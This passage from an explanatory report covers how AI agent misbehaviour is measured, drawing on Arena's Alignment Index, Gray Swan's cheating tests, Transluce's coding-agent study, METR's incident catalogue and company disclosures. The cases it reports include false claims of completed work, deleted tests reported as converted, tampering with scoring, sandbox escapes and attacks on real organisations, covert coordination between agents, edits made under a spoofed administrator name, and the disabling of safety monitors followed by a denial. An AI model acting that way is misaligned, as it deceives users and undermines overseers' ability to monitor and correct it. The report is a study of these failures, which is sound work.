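For each task, choosing C saves the company $1 and costs everyone else $9. If most buyers reason this way, C will have higher sales, a larger share of tokens and more loyal customers. An observer who took those figures as evidence of safety would wrongly conclude that C was the safer model.

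Lawsuits, regulation and bad publicity can shift some of the harm back onto the buyer. A bank may have to compensate customers if its AI agent leaks their records, so it has a reason to prefer a safer model. This works best when victims can find out what happened and which company was responsible. A fraud victim may never learn that a model wrote the messages, and the fraudster, who is the paying customer, is satisfied with the model.

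Buyers can misjudge even dangers to themselves if those dangers are rare. If a model destroys important files in one task out of 10,000, a customer who gives it 500 tasks has a 95% chance of never seeing it happen. A customer who never sees it will accurately remember good service and renew the contract. Harm may also be common but pleasant, as with the sycophantic models that people rated highly and wanted to use again.

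Some customers prefer fewer safeguards. Roleplay made up more than half of the tokens that OpenRouter's customers used on open models, and Aubakirova and colleagues attribute this partly to weaker content filters. Between May and late October 2025, proprietary models' share of all roleplay fell from about 70% to 42%. A developer can therefore lose traffic because its filters work, although price may also have contributed to the shift, and much of the roleplay is fiction that harms nobody.

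Safeguards can also lower a developer's place in a ranking and make traders lose their bets. When Anthropic brought Claude Fable 5 back on July 1, 2026, after the suspension under US export controls, it added programs that screen for dangerous requests, and these sometimes flag harmless coding and debugging work. Stricter screening could protect the public and still lower the model's coding average on LiveBench. A trader on Kalshi who expected Anthropic to tighten the screening further would have had good reason to bet against the company.

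## Misbehaviour found in real agent sessions

Session records can reveal misbehaviour that sales figures can't. For example, a customer who never finds out that a model deleted a file will keep paying for the model. In 2026 several organizations searched session records for misbehaviour by agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. They found severe misbehaviour in a small share of sessions and false reports of success in a larger share.

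### When a model recognizes a test

A model doing real work also sees fewer signs that it is being tested. Recognizing a test, known as evaluation awareness, may change a model's behaviour. This is a bigger problem for safety tests than for capability tests, because a model can pass an honesty test it recognizes by being honest only during the test, while it still has to solve the problems in a mathematics exam.

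Current models recognize some tests. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that in March 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found the answers online and decoded them. OpenAI saw more signs of recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Testers usually detect recognition by reading what a model writes, so they can miss a model that recognizes a test without mentioning it.

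An accident during testing shows how hard such results are to interpret. The AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often, which suggests that it hadn't simply mistaken real people for part of the simulation. Newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were being tested, so they may have become safer, better at recognizing the test, or both.

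A staged test can also make a model look worse than it is. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to show its "ability to play chess" on a computer that also had a strong chess program. Astra used the program in all 20 runs and never disclosed it. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, Astra used the program in none of five runs. The unclear instruction seems to explain why Astra used the program, but not why it failed to disclose this.

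In real sessions, the user wants something done and nobody has planted a shortcut to tempt the agent. However, nobody has prepared a correct answer either, so a reviewer has to work out from the log what happened. *Agents of Chaos* describes a compromise in which 20 AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with live agents, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the computer showed it had not. The researchers found this because they checked, which a busy user might not do.

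### Arena's Alignment Index

On October 8, 2026, Arena published its Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which people used agents for their own purposes. An AI judge, backed by human review, looked for three types of failure. Arena's examples of consequential failures include deleting files without permission and claiming to have run checks that the model never ran.

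Agents falsely claimed to have completed work in about 10% of all sessions and 48% of debugging sessions. If both figures cover the same sessions, debugging made up at most about 21% of them, because 48% of a larger share would exceed 10% of the total. If debugging made up 10% of sessions, the rate in all other work would have been about 6%. The rate may be higher in debugging because a program can appear to work while the original fault remains, so an agent can easily report a fix too early and the user will find it hard to dispute.

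The overall rate therefore depends heavily on what people ask for. A company that uses agents mainly to repair software should expect a rate of false claims far above 10%, and one that uses them to draft documents should probably expect a lower rate. Agent Arena's random assignment limits this problem in comparisons between models.

Arena found that alignment had improved across generations of models, but part of the improvement may come from greater ability. Suppose an older model fails at 40% of its tasks and a newer one at 20%, and both falsely report success after a quarter of their failures. The older model will make false claims in 10% of sessions and the newer one in 5%, although they are equally dishonest about failure. To separate the two effects, a reviewer would have to measure false claims as a share of failed tasks.

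### Why Grok 4.7 can rank near both ends

Arena named GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among its highest-scoring models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which launched in December, is a public record of safety tests, including one that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs and Grok 4.7 in 50.9% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Arena and Gray Swan broadly agree about Opus 5.5, but Grok 4.7 was one of the worst of the 20 models Gray Swan tested. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, but OpenAI released it too late for Arena's October comparison.

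Gray Swan's researchers wrote 25 scenarios in which an agent can take a shortcut, such as tampering with the program that scores its work. In one, an agent has to free up space in a storage area that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Arena's users did not design their tasks to contain such opportunities. How often a model cheats in ordinary use depends on both the opportunity and the model's response to it:

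rate in real use = share of sessions with an opportunity × chance of cheating when there is one

If 2% of real sessions offered a tempting shortcut and the models responded as they did in Gray Swan's scenarios, Grok 4.7 would cheat in about 1% of all sessions and Opus 5.5 in about 0.1%. That tenfold difference could easily be hidden in an index that also counts more common failures, such as unfounded claims that a job is done, so both rankings could be right. Arena's ranking is more useful to someone choosing a model for everyday jobs, while Gray Swan's is more useful to someone about to give an agent broad permissions on a shared system.

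The other possibility is that one of the measurements is poor. Arena's judge may miss cheating that leaves no obvious trace in a log. Gray Swan's scenarios may resemble tests closely enough for some models to recognize them, so a low score from Gray Swan could reflect evaluation awareness. That would not easily explain Grok's 50.9%, because a model that recognized the test would probably have misbehaved less.

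Twenty-five scenarios are also a small sample of the ways to cheat. Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times and reports a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% could mean that it cheated in 20% of runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. The average would then understate the risk for a customer whose work resembled that one scenario.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the argument that such small shortcuts are worth testing for because they are a warning sign of worse behaviour when more is at stake. Faisal says research that Anthropic published in August supports this argument, because models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously. Still, good behaviour in one area doesn't guarantee it in another. Google's newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting instructions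 hidden in outside material, but they cheated more often than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models.

Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train on them. It pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. But it also sells private tests to AI developers, so, like Arena, it ranks some of its potential customers.

### Dangerous requests, five times each

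Arena's first safety leaderboard for agents, which appeared on December 3, tested models in staged sessions using requests from real users. Arena searched 180,000 user conversations with AI models and picked out 735 requests that a model ought to refuse, involving hacking, fraud or invasion of privacy. It then gave each request five times to each of 15 open-weight models, in an isolated computing environment with no internet access, and had other models judge whether the agent had helped.

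The technology desk of the Chinese news site ifeng reported in *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* that the models complied in about 15% of runs on average (凤凰网科技, 2026). The rate was 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, and 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash. Models complied with 18.9% of fraud requests and 11.6% of hacking requests.

Across all five attempts, the average model complied at least once with 28.8% of the requests. If every run had an independent 15% chance of success, the figure would have been much higher:

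1 − (1 − 0.15)⁵ = 56%

Part of this difference arises because 15% is an average across models with different rates. But the same gap appears within a single model. If its runs were independent, M3.1 Flash would have complied at least once with about 95% of requests, but it did so with 68.3%. A model's compliance must therefore cluster on particular requests. The averages fit a simple pattern in which models comply half the time with 30% of requests and never comply with the other 70%, which would give 15% for one run and 29% for five.

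In this pattern, someone who repeats a vulnerable request will probably get help by the second or third attempt, but repeating any of the others will never work. Running each request ten times would raise the total only to 30%, so a tester would learn more by trying new requests than by repeating the old ones.

The leaderboard also suggests that starting with a tool call is a warning sign. Agents complied in 26.9% of runs that began with a tool call, compared with 2.1% of runs that began with a written reply. If these two groups include all the runs, about half began with a tool call, and those account for more than nine-tenths of the compliance. Making agents write first might reduce compliance, but it might not, since a model may write first because it is already going to refuse. In 29.5% of cases, the agent had already acted once before it refused. A reviewer who read only its last message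 would have counted some of these as clean refusals.

Arena calls the leaderboard a preview. No person rephrased a request after a model refused it, as a determined fraudster would. Arena had not yet tested closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, so the results can't show whether open models are more compliant.

### Coding sessions in the wild

Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, looked for misconduct in a narrower kind of work, coding. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a search for two behaviours in 8,600 sessions, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own staff and systems. An agent "oversells" when its report would lead a reasonable user to think the work was more complete or better tested than the evidence showed. It commits "monitor evasion" when it weakens a check on its work without permission.

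One agent was updating a program's tests. It failed to convert one, deleted it, and reported that it had converted the tests, although its private reasoning mentioned the deletion. Another agent was supposed to interview a user about a product's design, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent invented a choice for each and saved them all as the user's decisions. The user noticed only because they could not remember being asked anything.

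Severe monitor evasion occurred in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. Misconduct counted as severe only if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as sending unreviewed code straight to a live product. This threshold helps explain why the rates are far below Arena's 10% for false claims of completion. For example, an agent that wrote "verified" beside a menu link it had never seen would count as overselling, but not as severe.

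The researchers described each behaviour to Claude Fable, which drafted detailed marking rules, and then revised the rules by hand. Claude Opus 5 applied them to every session. The researchers checked severe cases in a random sample of 100 sessions and compared Claude Opus 5's verdicts with a small set that people had marked. Finally, GPT-5.6 Sol argued as strongly as it could that each severe case was innocent, then decided whether to overturn the verdict.

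This procedure should remove many false accusations, which was its main purpose. It does much less to find cases that the judge missed, because the second model examined only sessions already marked as severe, so the true rates could be higher. The study also can't rank models, because people chose which model to use for each job, and a model with a high rate may have had harder work or less careful supervision.

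### METR's catalogue of incidents

METR collects individual cases rather than estimating rates. By June 2026, its catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, listed 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against the user's intention. METR found 18 in its own tests of models' abilities, choosing the most interesting from more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. It used an AI agent to find another 24 in public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. It left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

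METR rates each case for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception, meaning what it did to avoid detection. Each scale has four levels, which depend on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. Claude Opus 4.7 then scored the cases within each level. Seven of the cases came from Opus 4.7's system card, so the model helped grade its own conduct, and AI judges tend to favour their own work.

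Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. That holds for the catalogued cases, but an agent that had successfully erased the evidence would be much less likely to be among them.

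Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Comparing the companies by these totals would penalize Anthropic for publishing more. METR itself warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch. A catalogue like this can prove that a type of misbehaviour occurs and show how it happens, but not how often, because nobody knows how many sessions the cases came from.

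### What a clean record can rule out

Arena's 90,000 sessions work out at about 3,300 for each of the 27 models. Suppose that one model had a clean record, with no case of some serious failure in its 3,300 sessions. If the failure has a probability p in each session, the chance of seeing none in n sessions is

P(no failures) = (1 − p)ⁿ

The highest rate that is still compatible with the clean record, at 95% confidence, is the p that makes this chance 5%:

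p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 3,300 sessions, p is about 0.0009, or roughly 900 failures per million sessions. If customers ran a million sessions a day with this model, it could fail seriously about 900 times a day and still have a clean record in Arena's data. The table gives the limit for other numbers of sessions, in failures per million. The last column is for a reviewer who detects only half of the failures, which doubles the limit.

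| Sessions with no failure found | Limit if reviewers detect every failure | Limit if they detect half |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 23,700 | 47,400 |
| 3,300 | 907 | 1,815 |
| 90,000 | 33 | 67 |
| 3 million | 1 | 2 |

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports one rate of severe misbehaviour as 0.0% in a set of 3,671 sessions. Because of rounding, that could be no cases or one. The upper limit on the true rate is about 800 per million sessions if there were none and about 1,300 if there was one.

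The calculation assumes that sessions are independent, and Arena's safety leaderboard shows how wrong that can be. In the pattern described above, where 30% of requests succeed half the time, two runs of the same request have a correlation, ρ, of about 0.41. The runs are then worth a smaller number of independent ones, given by

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of runs of each request. The 3,675 runs for each model tell a tester about as much about the average rate as 1,390 independent runs would. Real sessions may cluster by user instead. If 330 people contributed ten sessions each, and a failure depended entirely on how a person worked, the 3,300 sessions would count as only 330, and the limit would rise from about 900 per million to about 9,000.

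It also assumes that the sample resembles the use a reader cares about. People who try agents on a free public site may give them less valuable files and fewer permissions than a bank would. Even many clean sessions on Arena can't rule out a failure that requires access to a bank's payment system.

False alarms are the opposite problem. Suppose that one session in 10,000 contains a serious failure, and that an AI judge catches all of these but also wrongly flags 1% of the other sessions. In a million sessions, it will flag 100 with real failures and about 10,000 without, so only about one flag in a hundred will be correct. Transluce's second judge and human review both reduce this problem, but they take time, and any reviewer who dismisses flags too readily will also dismiss some real failures.

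### Incidents that outsiders could not see

Some of the worst known incidents happened in tests and experiments inside AI companies, without customers, so collections such as Arena's and SWE-chat can't contain them.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a supposedly offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were working on ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark from which OpenAI built its planted-flag test. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scoring program. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that details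 of how the agents had cooperated came out after that.

The public learned of that attack quickly because its victim could detect it and was willing to speak. The same was true when an independent agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. Anthropic (2026) calls this case a real-world warning sign. If the victim is unaware of an attack or stays silent, the public depends on the developer to disclose it.

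OpenAI's agents also took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving tasks together. From May 26, they made some edits under a name that looked identical to an administrator's but contained a Cyrillic letter. The incident became public only around the beginning of September. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that OpenAI seems to have known about it for many months. Anyone could read the wiki, but a visitor who found the odd messages would have had little reason to connect them with OpenAI.

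In a similar case, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), from the trade publication Information Age. Anyone who assessed OpenAI's agents from public evidence in July or August could not have taken the breach into account, however carefully they read user reports or repeated the published tests.

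By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June. It then described two recent cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring, and one agent had falsely denied doing so. Collins (2026) covered the disclosure in *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails*. These cases come closer to disabling a monitor than anything METR had in its catalogue in June. OpenAI eventually noticed them, but they show why a judge that depends on intact logs may not detect everything.

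The number of cases a company publishes is a poor measure of how its agents behave. A company that searches hard and reports what it finds will look worse than one that doesn't search. It would help readers tell the two apart if companies published the size and method of their searches, and the dates they found and disclosed each case.

Anthropic published some of this after it found Claude had also reached real systems during hacking tests. An outside partner had built the tests, and Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts the search flagged. This review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe.

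Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is not a rate of misbehaviour, because in many of those transcripts the model had no opportunity to reach the internet. Finding all four known incidents is a useful but weak check on the search, because a search that detected only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Outsiders could estimate the detection rate better by planting realistic incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the search found, but they would need Anthropic's permission and access to its records.
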